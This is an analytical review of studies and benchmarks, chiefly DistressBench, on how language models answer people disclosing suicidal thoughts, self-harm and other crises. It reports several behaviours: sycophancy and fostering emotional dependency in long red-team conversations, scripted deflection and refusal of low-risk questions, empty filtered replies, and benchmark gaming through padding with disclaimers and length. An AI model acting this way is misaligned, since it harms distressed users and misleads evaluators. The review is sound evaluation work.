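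The summary of *Beyond Simulations* misleadingly counts direct answers as "enabling or harmful content". In one of the medium-risk questions, someone says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. A direct answer could be an excellent reply to this person, who could be harmed by a deflection.

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) collected 2,046 messages from public datasets, covering suicidal thoughts, self-harm, panic, violent thoughts, substance abuse and risk-taking. Five models answered each message three times, and another model scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate) using an expert-designed protocol.

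GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 very rarely gave harmful replies. GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often, especially to people who mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. All five handled indirect signs of danger poorly and relied heavily on stock replies. The researchers conclude that safety work matters more than a model's size or whether it is open. GPT-5 nano is the smallest version of GPT-5, so its low rate of harmful replies fits that conclusion. But OpenAI may have changed both the pretraining data and the later training between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano, and outsiders can't separate their effects.

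The most detailed test so far is by Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations and revised a list of about ten criteria for each one. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation, and

score = total weight of the criteria that the reply meets / total weight of all the criteria

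For example, if three criteria have weights of 20, 10 and 5 and a reply misses only the second, it scores 25/35, or about 71%. The median model scored about the same (71.4%). Of the 25 models, Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest (88.4%) and Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest (41.2%). The median model met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations.

Reference replies that clinicians had revised scored 98.7%, which shows that a reply can meet nearly all the criteria. The score doesn't measure how well clinicians would do in a live chat, because a model had drafted most of the replies and the clinicians could see the criteria as they revised them.

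The table shows the share of weighted criteria that models met on each aspect of a reply. The best scores in different rows can come from different models.

| Aspect of the reply | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Shows compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognizes the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Gives resources the person can use | 70.3% | 86.6% |
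| De-escalates | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models are very good at leaving out what a reply should not contain, but much worse at taking active steps. The last row, on disclaimers, deserves little weight. Every conversation has a disclaimer criterion because the drafting instructions asked for one, and the clinicians hardly agreed on whether replies met it (agreement was 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

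Three language models scored the replies. Their majority verdict agreed with individual clinicians (0.73) slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64). Meta's Muse models took the top places, but Meta also partly owns Scale AI, which built the benchmark, and made one of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick. A panel without any of the original judges produced almost the same ranking, so bias in the judges probably doesn't explain the Muse models' lead. Length may explain part of it, since Muse Spark's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 across the models, and adjusting for length moved Muse Spark from first place to seventh.

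### Recognizing a crisis without doing enough about it

Rein and colleagues also looked at conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis. In 35.3% of them, the reply missed at least one criterion on resources, such as naming the right service or taking a particular safety step. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

The researchers examined 200 of these incomplete replies and found that 94.5% of the conversations offered some route to human help, usually a crisis line or an emergency service, while 5.5% offered none. If the same rate holds across the 35.3%, about 2% of the conversations in which the model had fully recognized the crisis offered no such route. Most of the failures were therefore vague or incomplete guidance. Models did not do noticeably better as the danger grew. They averaged 70.0% when the user was planning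 self-harm and 71.9% when the user was acting on the plan.

To test whether models leave these steps out because they can't produce them or because they don't consider them part of a good reply, the researchers showed 22 of the models one of their own failed replies beside a reply that met the missing criterion. They asked each model which message was better to send and, separately, which one met the criterion. For 85% of the lost weight, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but didn't think it was the better message. It couldn't tell the replies apart for only 4%.

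This result suggests that the main thing the models lack is the clinicians' standard, which post-training could supply by rewarding different replies. But some of the models' objections were to the particular reply they saw, not to the missing step. They preferred the alternative in 10% of cases when it came from a clinician and in 34% when it came from another model. The models may also be right in some cases, since a reply that skips a hotline number to ask a question first can be good.

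In an earlier study by McBain and colleagues, three models all rated possible replies to suicidal people as more appropriate than expert suicidologists did. A developer who used such models to score replies during post-training would risk rewarding replies that the experts would reject.

### Does the correction last through a conversation?

On DistressBench, models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer conversations, nearly all of which had three user messages. Models may do worse as a conversation goes on, or the longer conversations may be harder or have more demanding criteria.

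The scoring rule could also account for the whole gap. The judges scored only the last reply, so a model that gave a helpline number at the start and didn't repeat it got no credit for it. In 21% of the incomplete multi-message cases that the researchers examined, the model had earlier offered a way to get help but left it out of the final reply. If the judges had counted criteria met in any reply, another 13.5% of criteria would have been met. The researchers tried to measure the decline from one message to the next, but they withdrew the analysis because their clinicians' ratings of individual replies agreed barely better than chance.

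Evidence from much longer conversations is more worrying. In August 2025 OpenAI warned that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Two months later it estimated that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, though the comparison it showed involved requests for instructions, not disclosures. For an annex to DistressBench, testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and tried to make it misbehave. It did in 18. The testers labelled 15 conversations as sycophantic, meaning the model told users what they wanted to hear, and 10 as encouraging emotional dependency. Testers who are trying to cause failures will find more of them than ordinary users do, so these counts don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

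Long conversations also feature in lawsuits. By February 2026 a court had combined several mental-health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. According to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*, OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful-death suit and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. The plaintiffs' allegations don't establish why the model replied as it did.

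If post-training wears off during a conversation, the norms of web communities might show through again. Lu and colleagues' finding that emotional conversations move models away from their usual assistant character fits this idea, but it also fits others. Each explanation predicts something different about the later replies:

| Possible cause of drift | What the later replies should look like |
|---|---|
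| Return to peer-support norms | Personal stories and informal language, as on a forum |
| Training to please users | More agreement and praise, still in the assistant's voice |
| Continuing the conversation so far | The tone and mistakes of earlier replies, whoever wrote them |
| Too little training on long conversations | More errors on all subjects, including those unrelated to distress |

The evidence is strongest for training to please users. Sycophancy was the most common label in the long DistressBench conversations. Anthropic also gave its models older conversations in which Claude may have been too agreeable, and checked whether they changed course. Opus 4.5 did so appropriately 10% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37% of the time. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasised disagreeing with users, an emphasis it had reduced in Opus because people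 can find such disagreement excessive. Not all of the older conversations contained a mistake, so the low scores may exaggerate the problem, but the difference between the models suggests that post-training affects how often they change course.

Anthropic's other test with older conversations supports the third explanation. A model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes a bad start hard to correct. In such conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 91% of the time. Developers can therefore greatly reduce this kind of drift.

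A return to forum norms has the least support. The theatrical voice in Lu and colleagues' study didn't resemble a forum member's. But none of these studies counted personal stories or other signs of peer replies in the later messages, so it remains possible.

### Can safety training make replies worse?

*AI Safety Training Can Be Clinically Harmful* (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that safety training may itself teach models to deflect people with a script. Ash, for example, directly answered only 5% of McBain and colleagues' questions that clinicians considered very low risk. Someone who asks for basic facts about suicide, perhaps because they are worried about a friend, would usually not get a direct answer.

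Filters can also fail by leaving the user with no reply. One model in DistressBench, as its provider served it, returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that counted refusals as safe would have passed all of these empty replies.

Scripted replies are more common than silence. Astrin and colleagues report that untuned Gemma answered people in profound distress by recommending a mental health professional or praising their self-awareness, whereas CARE named the feeling they had expressed. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' finding about stock replies also supports this, as does the evidence that general refusal training affects how some small models respond to disclosures. Common Sense Media assessed Claude's risks for teenagers and found that Claude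 provided crisis resources but often misjudged whether to act as a source of information, a supportive listener or a guide to other help.

The best current models deserve criticism less for refusing or lecturing than for replies that say all the approved things without responding closely to the person. The median model on DistressBench avoided moralizing almost completely, and models scored nearly as well when users were explicit about harming themselves (70.7%) as when they were vague (71.6%). Anthropic's models refused fewer than 0.1% of harmless questions about suicide and self-harm.

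Benchmarks could make this worse if developers train models to score well on them. Nearly every DistressBench conversation has a criterion about resources and every one has a criterion about disclaimers, so adding both to every reply would raise a model's score. Longer replies also tend to score higher, and a typical reply from the top model is 747 words long. DistressBench didn't test whether someone in a crisis would read all of it. The more successful counsellors in Althoff and colleagues' study answered a person's opening message with about 16 words and then waited for an answer.
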